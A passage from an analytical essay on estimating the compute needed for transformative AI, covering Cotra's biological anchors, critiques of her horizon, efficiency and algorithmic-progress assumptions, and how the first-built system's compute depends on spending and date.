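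The reasoning is that evolution searched through compact genomes that each specify a large brain, which is a much smaller search than one through all possible large brains. This presupposes a kind of training that resembles evolution. The developer changes the compact description, lets the resulting system learn for a long time, and then finds out whether the change helped. As Epoch AI points out, such feedback is sparse, so the anchor makes sense only with a long horizon length, meaning that the model needs a lot of experience before it learns whether it did well. Cotra uses horizons of one to 32 subjective years, averaging about five. She takes the number of trials from trends in existing models, but assuming one trial per parameter gives a similar result:

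7.5e8 trials × 1.6e8 seconds × 1e16 FLOP/s ≈ 1e33 FLOP

Epoch AI gives her median as about 1e33 FLOP, which is a billion times the lifetime sum and a hundred-millionth of the evolution anchor. It is lower than the evolution anchor because she assumes that developers can search much more efficiently than evolution did, by calculating which small changes to the parameters would improve the result instead of waiting for helpful mutations.

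On one reading, the anchor implies that researchers could design such a compact model within two to five years. Cotra is quite sceptical of this. Ordinary networks perform between one and 100 FLOP per parameter at each step, while this model would perform more than ten million per parameter per subjective second. Researchers would have to learn how genes specify a brain, or invent something equally effective without that knowledge. They would also have to hope that today's training methods worked on the model.

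She finds another reading more plausible. Developers would train an ordinary large network, mostly on tasks with quick feedback, and the size of the genome would indicate only how many long trials they had to add. But she thinks this reading, too, should already have produced better results. A mouse's genome is about as large as ours, so she calculated the cost of training a model with a tenth of a mouse brain's capacity to learn new video games, using one hour-long trial per parameter:

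1e11 FLOP/s × 3,600 seconds × 7.5e8 trials = 2.7e23 FLOP

This would have cost about $2.25 million in 2020, compared with roughly $200 million for an ordinary network of that size. Researchers had tried and failed to build models that learn complex games within minutes of experience. She took their failure as substantial evidence against the anchor.

Bytes are also a poor measure of difficulty, because the length of a description does not show how hard it was to find. Counting the bytes in the genome gives mice and people the same number of parameters, although people can review a scientific paper and mice cannot. Cotra also did not estimate how much of the genome concerns the brain. Byrnes compares the genome to code, which engineers write without training it one byte at a time. Under that comparison, the whole calculation is misplaced.

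### How much more or less than a lifetime

Cotra does not expect a machine to learn with as little computation as a child. She centres the lifetime anchor's distribution at 1e27 FLOP, about a thousand times the brain's own lifetime total, and calls the factor somewhat arbitrary. Her main evidence is the amount of data used to train existing models. GPT-3 trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of reading and AlphaStar on 10,000 lifetimes of play, yet neither was transformative. She also cites Christiano's finding that human technologies tend to take 1,000 to 100,000 times as much energy to manufacture as their natural counterparts. She applies this to the brain by treating a lifetime's learning as its manufacture.

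Byrnes argues that the manufacturing comparison counts the same inefficiency twice, because Carlsmith's 1e15 FLOP/s already describes a computer. He estimated that a machine running at that rate would draw 200 kilowatts, or 10,000 times as much power as a brain. In his view, it makes no sense to add another factor of a thousand to account for machines being generally less efficient than organisms. Commenters told him that graphics chips would use far less power than he assumed, but his argument doesn't depend on the exact figure. His objection doesn't affect Cotra's point about data, because a system that learns less from each example needs more training however one converts neurons to FLOP.

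On data, Byrnes answers that existing models learn differently from brains, and that a brain-like algorithm should need about as much experience as a brain. He expects such an algorithm to take much less than 1e24 FLOP once programmers have spent a few years making it efficient, because they would not have to simulate brain cells.

By 2025 he expected that one consumer gaming chip could train a human-level system from scratch, using about a thousandth of the compute that developers were spending on language models in 2022. Training Google's PaLM, a language model from that year, took 2.5e24 FLOP. The gaming chip in his 2023 estimate, the RTX 4090, could perform a thousandth of that (2.5e21 FLOP) in about a year at its rated speed of 8.3e13 FLOP/s. One reader objected in a reply to *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* that such chips reach their rated speed only on dense tables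 of numbers, while few of the brain's connections are active at any moment. A brain-like program might therefore run much more slowly.

### Low totals and models that have passed them

Cotra considered low totals unlikely because companies could already afford that much compute. AlphaStar cost about $1 million to train, and she reasoned that if 1e23 FLOP or slightly more were enough for a transformative model, somebody would probably have built one, or at least models with a massive economic effect. She therefore gave totals below 1e23 FLOP a probability of about zero and reduced the probability of totals up to 1e27, with smaller reductions for higher totals. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's distribution and, according to Epoch AI, left its median at about 1e28. In her overall forecast, she weighted the lifetime anchor at 5% and the genome anchor at 10%.

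Her argument is strong against the idea that any reasonable method would work at 1e24 FLOP. It is much weaker against the idea that an undiscovered algorithm would, since companies can't use an algorithm that nobody has found, however much money they have. The lack of success is still some evidence that such an algorithm is hard to find, and this evidence gets stronger as more people look without finding one.

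The same distinction applies to the models that have since passed the lifetime sum. PaLM used two and a half times as much compute as a human childhood, yet could not do everything an adult's brain does. This shows that 1e24 FLOP is not enough for every method, but it is weak evidence about what a brain-like algorithm would need. The success of a larger language model would not confirm the lifetime anchor either, because such a model learns from far more text than anyone could read and may owe its abilities to that. Byrnes still sees brain-like AI as a separate path. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, he maintains that today's language models are not AGI, and that a focus on their "book smarts" obscures large gaps in their ability to plan and to carry out long projects on their own.

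His 2021 argument assumes that human intelligence depends on a learning algorithm very different from today's networks, that people can understand it, and that they will eventually find it. He did not fully believe these assumptions himself. When a commenter asked why anyone should accept them, he answered that he was arguing only for what followed if they were true. If the algorithm is too complicated for people to design, developers will need an automated search, and the lifetime estimate does not include the compute for that search.

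If he is right, the forecast depends mainly on when somebody discovers the algorithm, which we can't predict by counting neurons or FLOP. Cheaper computing may help by letting more researchers test candidate algorithms at full scale. Byrnes estimated only how long development would take after the discovery. Deep learning took about seven years to go from AlexNet, an influential 2012 image classifier, to language models with a billion parameters. He guessed that turning a rough brain-like program into industrial tools would take three to six years, because much of the equipment and expertise already exists.

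## A transformative model trained with the methods of 2020

Nobody can say when someone will discover a brain-like learning algorithm, so a forecaster may prefer a reference model that doesn't depend on one. Cotra estimated how many FLOP developers in 2020 would have needed to train a transformative model with the methods they already had, supposing they could use as much compute as they wanted. Her six anchors are rival estimates of this quantity. In her forecast, she gives the evolution, lifetime and genome anchors a combined weight of 25%. She gives another 65% to the other three, which start from the brain's running compute and extrapolate trends in ordinary neural networks.

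A transformative model is a single trained model that would bring about transformative AI if many copies of it were put to work. Cotra measures its effect by economic growth. The world economy doubles about every 25 years, and a transformative model would cut that to two and a half. In an interview with Daniel Filan, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Filan 2021), she gave as an example a virtual human who could do a remote worker's job about as well, as quickly and as cheaply as a person. She expects the real model to be somewhat less capable overall, with gaps in some abilities and superhuman skill in others.

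Cotra's definition limits developers to the methods of 2020 but gives them about two to five years to tune an architecture or adapt a known technique. She also assumes that they have all the data and simulated environments they need.

Nobody could have paid for such a project in 2020. At her optimistic figure of 1e17 FLOP per dollar, $30 billion would have bought 3e27 FLOP. Her lowest neural-network estimate, 1e31 FLOP, would have cost $100 trillion, more than the world economy produced that year.

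### From the brain to a model ten times its size

Cotra starts from a central figure of 1e15 FLOP/s for the brain, taken from Carlsmith's work. She measures the compute needed to run the model in FLOP per subjective second, because a computer can run the same model faster or slower than human thought. In her example, which Epoch AI repeats, a language model's subjective second is the time it takes to process three or four words, the number a person reads in a second. A model that used 1,000 times as many FLOP/s as a brain, but read 3,000 to 4,000 words a second, would use about as many FLOP per subjective second as the brain does.

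She then makes two adjustments. A transformative model doesn't have to do everything a brain does, which might save a factor of ten. But the things engineers design tend to be less efficient than the things evolution produced, and she told Filan that the gap is a couple of orders of magnitude:

1e15 × 100 ÷ 10 = 1e16 FLOP per subjective second

The factor of 100 comes from comparing human products with natural ones. According to Cotra, eyes have many more effective pixels than cameras, are smaller, and take less energy to make. Solar panels convert sunlight more efficiently than leaves, but they cost far more to manufacture. Christiano briefly surveyed such pairs and found that the human product tended to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to operate. Cotra thinks this is because evolution had billions of years to improve its designs, while a tiny fraction of humanity has worked on cameras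 for about a century.

In 2026 David Schneider-Joseph pointed out a weakness in this step, which the blogger Scott Alexander reported in *Open Thread 422*. Most of the comparisons, such as kidneys with dialysis machines, have little to do with the state of machine learning in 2020 and would have given a very similar answer 20 years earlier or later. One comparison does depend on the date because it uses the energy efficiency of a V100 chip, but that is a property of hardware, not algorithms. So although Cotra's definition fixes the methods at 2020, the evidence for this adjustment hardly depends on those methods.

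### Parameters and data

The next step is to estimate how many parameters a model of this size would have. In a typical network, each parameter accounts for 1 to 100 FLOP per forward pass, which is one run of the network from input to output. Cotra estimates that a model working at human speed would need 0.1 to 10 forward passes a second. Each synapse in the brain carries a signal about 0.1 to 2 times a second, and people speak about 2.5 words a second. The fastest human reactions take about 100 milliseconds, which would require ten passes a second.

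Multiplying these ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, so a model that runs on 1e16 FLOP per subjective second could have anywhere from 1e13 to 1e17 parameters. Cotra expects developers to try to keep the number down, because a model with fewer parameters needs less data. She settles on a ratio of about 30:

1e16 ÷ 30 ≈ 3e14 parameters

This is slightly fewer parameters than the brain has synapses, and about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3 had. The ratio of parameters to computation reflects how engineers usually built networks in 2020, but other designs are possible. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997, did a great deal of computation with few learned parameters. GShard, a 2020 design from Google, has a huge number of parameters but uses only a small fraction of them in each pass.

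Cotra combines these quantities in one formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

- F is the model's running compute, in FLOP per subjective second.
- H is the horizon length, in subjective seconds per data point.
- P is the number of parameters.
- K and α describe how the amount of data a model needs grows with its number of parameters. Cotra's central value for α is 0.8, and she uses 1,700 for K in a worked example.

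K × P^α is the number of data points. Because α is less than one, a model with ten times as many parameters needs only about 6.3 times as many data points. For 3e14 parameters, the formula gives:

1,700 × (3e14)^0.8 ≈ 6.5e14 data points

### What counts as one data point

Horizon length is the largest source of uncertainty in these estimates. A language model that predicts the next word gets feedback on each prediction immediately, so each word is a data point. A program that learns *StarCraft* only from wins and losses gets one data point from a ten-minute game. A student who spends an hour on a difficult maths problem before looking up the answer gets one an hour. Under natural selection, one data point can take an animal's whole life, because the feedback is whether it leaves offspring.

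Unreliable feedback also increases the amount of data a model needs, but Cotra treats it separately from horizon length. She was willing to assume that trends in existing models already reflected typical amounts of noise, but not typical horizon lengths, because horizons had been growing as researchers moved to harder tasks. In 2015 they trained programs on Atari games to maximize rewards over roughly the next seven seconds. By 2020 they were training programs for *StarCraft* and *Dota*, another complex video game, to maximize rewards over the next five to ten minutes.

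She divides the possible horizons into three bands and estimates the training compute for each:

| Horizon | Length of one data point | Middle value | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 1e31 | 20% |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | 9 hours | 3e34 | 30% |
| Long | 12 days to 32 years | 1 year | 1e38 | 15% |

With her central values for the other terms, the middle of the short and long bands gives:

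short: 1e16 × 32 × 6.5e14 ≈ 2e32 FLOP

long: 1e16 × 3.2e7 × 6.5e14 ≈ 2e38 FLOP

The long-horizon result is close to her median, but the short-horizon result is 20 times her median. Epoch AI gives her short-horizon median as 1e32. She combines wide probability distributions instead of single values, so the results don't have to match exactly. The factor of 20 is also small compared with the factor of a million between the two horizons.

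The formula also magnifies errors in the size of the model. If F is ten times too high, P will be too, and the total will be too high by a factor of 10 × 10^0.8, or about 63. The factor of 100 that Schneider-Joseph questioned therefore raises the training estimates about 4,000-fold.

### Which horizon the task requires

Cotra thought that short-horizon training could automate a lot of useful work, or make it much more efficient. To build a customer-service system, for example, developers could train a model on internet text, then on transcripts of service calls, and improve it further with customers' ratings. She guessed that similar methods would work for more than 5% of paid labour. Most of that work consists of short, fairly repetitive pieces, and it is easy to tell whether each piece went well.

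She argues for a long horizon because she thinks a transformative model would probably need meta-learning to pick up new jobs or unfamiliar fields of research. Evolution probably selected brains for efficient learning over many generations, most of which lasted months or years. It may therefore take months or years of experience to tell which of two similar models learns better.

This would help explain why researchers in 2020 had no model that could master a new video game within a few hours of play. Cotra assumed that such a model would need at least 3e9 parameters, 1e11 FLOP per subjective second and data points an hour long:

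1e11 × 3,600 × 1,700 × (3e9)^0.8 ≈ 2e25 FLOP

Her $200 million figure for an ordinary network comes from this calculation. That is a high price for a model with little commercial value, so the fact that no one had built one was not evidence that 2020 methods couldn't do it.

Developers may be able to shorten the horizon. People can reward a model now for behaviour that will help later, as parents praise a child for brushing her teeth. A model can also learn short steps of reasoning and chain them to reach a complicated decision. Some long-term skills may matter less than they seem. OpenAI's *Dota* program had a horizon of about two minutes but won games that typically last 20 minutes, because its superb fast combat made up for its mediocre strategy.

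Most real tasks mix short and long horizons, and the average depends heavily on the mixture. If 99% of the data points last one second and 1% last a year, the average is about three and a half days. Cotra also considered a pattern in which a fixed share of the data goes to the shortest timescale, the same share of the remainder goes to the next, and so on up to 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes if that share is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%, and training takes about 150,000 times as much compute in the second case.

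Alexander returns to these estimates in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), citing measurements by METR, an organisation that tests the length of tasks AI systems can complete. By February 2026, systems could do most tasks that take people seconds and were approaching tasks that take a day, but AGI had not arrived. He concludes that this rules out the estimate based on seconds.

But METR measures the length of a task that a finished system can do, while Cotra's H is how long a model works during training before it gets feedback. Language models did most of their learning by predicting the next word, and they can now work for hours on a task. Developers have also trained them on longer tasks, so it is hard to say how much each kind of training contributed. Still, the models' ability to work on long tasks supports the idea that skills learned over short horizons carry over to longer ones,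 which would make the short-horizon estimate more plausible.

### The cost of playing Go with the methods of 2006

Cotra's definition assumes that the methods of 2020 would succeed with some amount of compute. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) tests this assumption by applying it to older methods. Cotra expected better algorithms to halve the compute needed for a task every two to three years. If algorithms had already been improving at that rate, he argues, a program built with the methods of 2006 could have played professional-level Go with only 8 to 16 times as much compute as AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best players in 2016.

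Yudkowsky finds this absurd. In 2006 researchers were only beginning to find ways to train networks with more than about three layers, and making a network wider didn't help much. They had no standard way to get better results by using far more compute. Netflix was running a competition to predict how people would rate films, and the winning entry in 2007 averaged the predictions of 107 small models. Yudkowsky says averaging many models was about the best anyone could do with extra effort at the time.

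Strictly speaking, the Go question has a finite answer. A full-sized board has about 2e170 legal positions, so a program with unlimited time and memory could play perfectly by examining every possible continuation. The methods of 2006, or even 1960, would have been enough in principle, but the number of FLOP required doesn't help predict when a program would beat a professional. A cleverer use of 2006 techniques might have needed far less computation, and nobody knows how much less.

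Allowing a few years of effort makes the date harder to interpret. Researchers with unlimited compute in 2006 might have discovered within five years that deep networks work very well at large scale. It would then be unclear whether their program still used the methods of 2006. The same problem applies to 2020, since researchers who can run experiments of any size may discover things that no one knew in 2020.

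Extrapolating from 2020 was more reasonable, because by then researchers had seen networks improve steadily as they added compute. Yudkowsky accepted that this was new, but he suspected that a GPT model scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving soon after it passed GPT-3's level. Language models have since gone far beyond GPT-3, which counts against his guess. But developers changed the training methods as well as the scale, so nobody has tested how far the unchanged design would go.

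Cotra assigned a 10% probability to the compute requirement being higher than all her anchors, to cover the possibility that 2020 methods would fail. She could not estimate how much higher the requirement would be in that case. When she calculated dates, she assumed that in this case nobody would develop transformative AI before 2100.

Yudkowsky's broader objection is that the compute needed for AI depends on how much people know about building it, and that nobody knows what this relationship looks like. He compares computation with energy. A brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy so differently. He expects them to use computation just as differently.

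In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, says he would take a forecast based on energy seriously if AI had steadily improved as it used more energy, and if it had shown insect-like abilities at around the energy use of an insect. He thinks computation comes much closer to meeting these conditions. This answers the charge that the comparison is arbitrary, but it doesn't show that the trend continues up to a transformative model.

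### A limit on the date

Karnofsky doubts that anyone will build transformative AI in the way Cotra's estimates describe, by training one huge model through brute-force trial and error. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he expects AI systems to spread through the economy and gradually become less narrow as developers gain data, money and better designs. Eventually, he expects, some combination of these systems would automate enough science and technology to be transformative.

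He values the estimates because they help limit the date by which transformative AI is likely to be developed. Once developers can afford a method that works, somebody will probably use that method or a cheaper one. Cotra projects that by 2060 developers will be able to afford some extremely large training runs, with models ten times the size of a brain, so he would be mildly surprised if nobody had developed transformative AI by then. He gave it at least a 10% chance by 2036, a 50% chance by 2060, and about a two-in-three chance by 2100.

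Cotra interpreted her model similarly but more cautiously. In passages that Karnofsky quotes, she expected it to overestimate the chance of transformative AI in the short term, around 2025, because developers would have had little time to assemble data and test their systems. She expected it to underestimate the chance in the long term, around 2075, because by then somebody would probably have found an entirely different way to build such a system. On balance, she treated the model's output as a rough central estimate.

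Yudkowsky had anticipated the argument about limits. In his essay, an imaginary representative of Open Philanthropy suggests that the calculation at least gives a soft upper bound on the compute required. Yudkowsky replies that it does so only if the design can produce human-level intelligence, which he doubts. The representative then points out that he can't also call the estimate predictably too high, since it could be too low if the design doesn't work. Yudkowsky concedes that this is partly fair. He answers that the biological estimate gives very little information about dates, and that he has other reasons to expect AI sooner.

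A compute estimate gives an upper bound on the date only if suitable training data is also available. One reader of Karnofsky's reply objected that nobody knows which data or environments would teach a model to do transformative work, and that a shortage of them might hold developers back more than a shortage of compute. Another answered that a company spending $10 billion on a training run could spend another $1 billion on data, enough to pay 2,000 professionals $100,000 a year for five years.

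This answer is much more convincing for short horizons than for long ones. The company would get 10,000 years of human work, but the long-horizon case needs 6.5e14 data points that each last about a year. People could supply or grade only a tiny fraction of them. Cotra imagines copies of the model competing and cooperating in rich simulated worlds that run far faster than human speed. The long-horizon estimate is therefore an upper limit only if developers can build such worlds and success in them carries over to real work.

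### Whether to average the anchors

Cotra takes a weighted average of the probability distributions for all her anchors. David Roodman, who reviewed a draft of her report in 2020, objected that the anchors contradict one another. They are all supposed to measure the same quantity, so he thought she was discarding information by not requiring them to agree. The usual Bayesian way to combine uncertain measurements is to multiply their distributions, which favours values that are possible under all of them.

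Averaging the distributions and multiplying them can give very different results. Suppose one anchor puts the requirement near 1e31 FLOP and another puts it near 1e38, with equal uncertainty. Averaging keeps a peak near each value. If the distributions are normal on a logarithmic scale, multiplying them gives a single peak near 3e34, even if that value is unlikely under both anchors. Roodman found this strange but argued that the peak is the least unlikely estimate, given both pieces of evidence.

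Averaging Cotra's short-horizon and long-horizon estimates fits her definition better than multiplying them. They are different hypotheses about what training requires, and at most one of them can be right, so someone who doesn't know which is right should keep both possibilities open. Multiplying makes sense for noisy readings of the same quantity, such as the temperatures shown by two thermometers in one room.

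Roodman also suggested replacing the separate anchors with a single model with two levels of training. At one level, a network adjusts its parameters, as an animal learns during its life. At the other, researchers or evolution adjust the design, and each complete training run provides the information for one adjustment. This would connect the lifetime and evolution anchors instead of treating them as alternatives, but it would require estimating how many designs developers must try.

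Cotra told Filan that choosing the weights was the most subjective part of her work. As a check, she weighted all the anchors equally, then kept only the three neural-network estimates and weighted those equally. Neither change moved the median much, although equal weights noticeably changed the probability of transformative AI within five or ten years.

Alexander likewise reports that keeping only the medium-horizon estimate hardly changes the forecast, because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out. A critic on the forum LessWrong called this a poor defence, arguing that if the same reasoning also produces absurd extremes, such as an estimate that consists almost entirely of nematodes, people should be suspicious of the middle as well. The three neural-network estimates also share values for F, K, P and α. An error in any of these would move all three in the same direction, so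 averaging them would not correct it.

### The separate term for better algorithms

Fixing the methods at 2020 let Cotra estimate a compute requirement without guessing what researchers would invent next. Forecasting when transformative AI will arrive does require that guess, so she separately estimated how quickly better algorithms would reduce the requirement. She then combined this with forecasts of chip prices and spending to estimate when developers could afford enough compute. The result, as Alexander recounts in *Biological Anchors*, was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

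Cotra said she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other major part of her model. She relied mainly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained six image classifiers dating from 2012 to 2019 until each matched the accuracy of AlexNet. The newest needed about 44 times fewer FLOP than AlexNet had, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for a transformative model, with a halving every two to three years, because researchers can work directly on a well-defined image test, but no one could yet measure how much compute a transformative model needs.

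The actual rate was much faster. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander uses John Crox's comparison of the assumptions in a later version of Cotra's model with Epoch AI data for 2020 to 2025. Effective compute, which is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, grew by a factor of 10.7 a year, while Cotra had expected about 3.6. Algorithmic efficiency grew by a factor of about 3 a year instead of 1.3, and the amount of computation grew by a factor of 3.6 instead of roughly 2.8.

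Five years of growth at 10.7 times a year gives about 230 times as much effective compute as five years at 3.6 times a year. When Crox put the new rates into the later model, its date for AGI moved to 2030. Alexander blames the choice of task for most of the error. Matching AlexNet had become easy by 2019, and later research found that algorithms improve much faster on tasks at the frontier of what AI can do. Marius Hobbhahn criticised Cotra in 2022 for treating the rate as a single fixed value. A range of values might have shown how strongly the forecast depended on the rate.

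Faster growth also makes the forecast date depend less on the choice of horizon. Cotra's short-horizon and long-horizon medians differ by a factor of ten million. Effective compute would take 12 to 13 years to grow that much at 3.6 times a year, but about seven at 10.7 times a year. Alexander concludes that most of her framework held up and that one badly estimated term spoiled the forecast.

This conclusion relies on effective compute having a clear meaning. Saying that algorithms have become three times as efficient means that the old methods would need three times as much compute to produce the same results. Researchers can check this by training an old design until it matches a new one, as Hernandez and Brown did in reverse, but not for an ability that the old design has never shown at any affordable size. The Go example raises the same problem, because researchers may be unable to say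 how much compute would make up for a missing idea.

Recent models have not tested Cotra's estimate of the 2020 requirement either. If algorithms had improved threefold every year from 2020 to 2026, a training run of 1e26 FLOP in 2026 would be equivalent to about 7e28 FLOP with the methods of 2020, which is still less than a hundredth of her short-horizon median. Her median would look too high if such a run produced a transformative model, but a run that failed to produce one would be little evidence for or against her estimate.

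Alexander and his critic on LessWrong also disagree about whether the kind of change Yudkowsky predicted has already happened. Around 2024, developers began to get much better results by using more test-time compute, which means letting a model do more processing before it answers. Alexander considers this change important but too small to count as a new paradigm. The critic argues that it is exactly what Yudkowsky had in mind, since GPT-5 seems to have used at most about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation used about a hundred times as much as the one before.

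Another reader partly defended Cotra, arguing that the extra processing soon costs more than hiring a person, so it can't replace larger training runs for long. Even so, developers can sometimes get the same result with less training by using more processing each time the model runs, and Cotra's formula has no term for this tradeoff.

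## The first system that people actually build

For a forecaster who wants to know when machines will do people's work, the most direct reference model is the first system built that can do it. One of Carlsmith's findability constraints counts only the systems that people will actually build, or only the first of them. The estimate is then the FLOP/s that the first such system uses to perform the brain's tasks, and the matching training figure is the FLOP its developers used to train it.

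This definition bears more directly on timing than the others. The minimum compute for the tasks gives only an earliest possible date, and the compute for a method known to be sufficient gives only a rough latest date. The first system's compute is the amount that developers will have when they build it. They can look this number up in their records once the system exists, but forecasters have to predict it before then.

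Working AI systems are better evidence for this prediction than neurons are, because developers usually make a new model by changing one that already works. Suppose neuroscientists proved that a faithful model of the brain's dendrites takes 1e18 FLOP/s. A company training a language model would have no reason to make its model larger, so a forecast of the first system's compute should hardly change. The discovery would matter much more if the company were copying the brain.

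Some earlier estimates used AI systems as evidence. Carlsmith reports that Eric Drexler compared the brain with networks for recognising images, transcribing speech and translating text, and concluded in 2019 that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's capacity. Drexler had to judge what share of a brain each network matched. To predict the first system that people build, we can skip that judgement and look at how much compute successive models use and what they can do.

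This definition is a poor measure of computing capacity. If engineers tried to replace a V100 graphics chip, the first machine that did all its jobs might perform far more than the V100's 1e14 FLOP/s, because first attempts are often inefficient. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know when the first system will be built.

### What people could build and what they will build

Carlsmith separates systems people will build from systems they could build with specified resources. OpenAI's GPT-5 shows how much these can differ. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, continuing the trend of earlier GPT models would have taken about 1e27 FLOP of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. GPT-5, released in 2025, used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, which came out a few months earlier.

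OpenAI probably had enough chips for the larger run. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimated that the company had about 500,000 at the start of 2025 and that the run would have needed at least 200,000. But the run would have used around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when the company also needed chips to serve customers and run experiments. Researchers had also found ways to improve a model that took less compute.

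The gap is wide at Anthropic too. In the third quarter of 2026 the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, as Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, calculates. It had spent $433 million in the whole of 2023. Suppose a dollar rents one chip for half an hour and the chip does 4e14 useful FLOP/s:

one dollar: 1,800 seconds × 4e14 FLOP/s ≈ 7e17 FLOP

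one quarter's spending: 1e10 dollars × 7e17 FLOP ≈ 7e27 FLOP

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 1e26 FLOP to train. At the price above, 1e26 FLOP costs about $140 million. Anthropic's spending in one quarter would buy about 70 times that much, so a forecaster who asked what the company could train with that money would describe a model that needs far more compute than most of those it chose to release.

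The comparison also shows that a system's training total covers only a small part of the cost of building it. Much of the remaining money pays for serving customers, but some pays for the experiments researchers use to decide which training run to attempt. If the first human-level system takes 1e26 FLOP to train, a newcomer with exactly 1e26 FLOP and no experimental results probably couldn't build it.

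A "could build" estimate has to state the engineers' knowledge, data and time as well as their compute. Nobody may ever check it, because companies rarely carry out the run that a forecaster imagines. A "will build" estimate can eventually be checked, but it depends on prices, competition and caution. A voluntary delay, for example, changes what people will build by a given date but not what they could build. Vladimir Nesov mentions such a delay in *backslashN's Shortform*, replying to the pseudonymous backslashN (2026), where he says Anthropic has put off a pretraining run until January 2027.

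### A requirement that depends on the date

Forecasters normally start with a compute requirement and work out when developers will be able to afford it. With this definition, the requirement itself depends on the date, because a system built later will use better algorithms and cheaper chips.

A simple example shows the problem. Suppose that training a human-level system with today's methods would take 1e28 FLOP, and that the largest run anyone will pay for today is 1e26. Suppose also that better algorithms cut the requirement sixfold every year. That is roughly the rate that Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), after placing many models and tests on a single scale. If the largest affordable run grows by a factor of g each year, the first system arrives after t years, when the two amounts meet:

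1e26 × g^t = 1e28 ÷ 6^t, so (6g)^t = 100

| Yearly growth of the largest run | Years until the first system | Its training compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 | 1e26 FLOP |
| 3 times | 1.6 | 6e26 FLOP |
| 10 times | 1.1 | 1.3e27 FLOP |

The task and the rate of algorithmic progress are the same in every row, but the first system's training compute varies by a factor of 13. Faster spending brings the system sooner, but the system then needs more compute because developers have had less time to improve their methods. A forecaster therefore can't start from the first system's compute, because it is a result of the forecast.

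Solving for the date and the compute together removes the circularity, as the equation shows. But someone still has to supply the 1e28, the amount of compute that today's methods would need. That amount follows Cotra's definition, with a later year in place of 2020, so it again raises the question of whether today's methods would work at all.

The compute needed to run a system also depends on commercial choices. A company can train a smaller model on more text than would be most efficient for training alone, and recover the extra cost because each answer is cheaper to produce. Two companies with the same knowledge might build first systems that differ several-fold in FLOP/s because one expects more customers.

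### Wasteful machines and simple designs

First versions of a technology often waste resources. In the discussion of his essay on brain efficiency, Jacob Cannell agreed that the first AGI would probably be less efficient than the brain in several important ways. In his example, 1,000 graphics chips running 1,000 brain-sized agents would draw a megawatt, or a kilowatt per agent, which is 50 times what a brain uses.

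By his estimate, a graphics chip performs about as many FLOP/s as a brain but has roughly a thousandth of its memory and memory bandwidth, so he chose 1,000 chips to hold one brain-sized network. Once the network is loaded, the same chips can perform enough FLOP/s to run 1,000 copies of it, so running one copy costs almost as much as running 1,000. If each chip performs 1e15 FLOP/s, the first system uses 1e15 FLOP/s if we count one copy's share and 1e18 if we count the smallest machine that can run it. This difference doesn't appear in Carlsmith's estimate because he assumes ample memory, but a company would have to buy all 1,000 chips even to run one copy.

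Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, answered that energy use is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive. He had the impression that energy was less than a tenth of the cost of computing, so developers could buy more energy. He and Cannell agreed that a system using a billion times as much power as a brain would be impractical because it would need 20 gigawatts, while one using a thousand times as much would need only 20 kilowatts.

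Cannell thought the limit was a factor of less than 10,000, because an AGI has to compete with human workers. A factor of 10,000 means 200 kilowatts, which costs $20 an hour at ten cents a kilowatt-hour. Many workers earn less than that, but a surgeon or a senior engineer earns far more. The first system that can do a job at any price may therefore appear well before the first one an employer would choose, so a forecaster has to say which one the forecast is about.

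Kokotajlo also makes a more general argument by comparing brains with birds. He says evolution tends to produce intricate and efficient things, even where a simple and inefficient design would serve human purposes almost as well or better. Aircraft designers did not have to match a bird's energy efficiency. He concludes that the brain's complexity and efficiency are almost no evidence that transformative AI will be hard to build.

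If he is right, the first system could be much simpler than a brain and still use more compute. The argument removes a reason for pessimism, but it doesn't show that a simple design for general intelligence exists. Engineers found a simple design for flight, but they haven't found one for a machine that copies itself from raw materials, as a living cell does.

Kokotajlo also disputed Cannell's view that a lack of knowledge was holding AGI back. He replied that many different advances would each be sufficient, and that the obstacle worth naming is the one people are likely to overcome first. He expected larger models on large supercomputers to produce AGI before anyone had a great insight that made existing chips sufficient. Developers have since increased their spending enormously, as he expected, but Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. The first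 system will probably depend heavily on both greater spending and better algorithms.

### The arithmetic of one open model

Companies seldom publish the size of their best models, so a worked example has to use an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released one called Kimi K2 in July 2025. It processes text in tokens, pieces that average about three-quarters of an English word. Its network is a mixture of experts, which means it has many specialised parts and sends each token through only a few of them. Moonshot reports that the model has about 1 trillion parameters, uses 32 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens.

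Running the model takes about one multiplication and one addition for each active parameter. Training takes about three times as much per token, because the program must also work out how to adjust the parameters. A person who reads three or four words a second gets through about five tokens:

one token: 2 × 3.2e10 = 6.4e10 FLOP

reading speed: 6.4e10 × 5 ≈ 3e11 FLOP/s

training: 6 × 3.2e10 × 1.55e13 ≈ 3e24 FLOP

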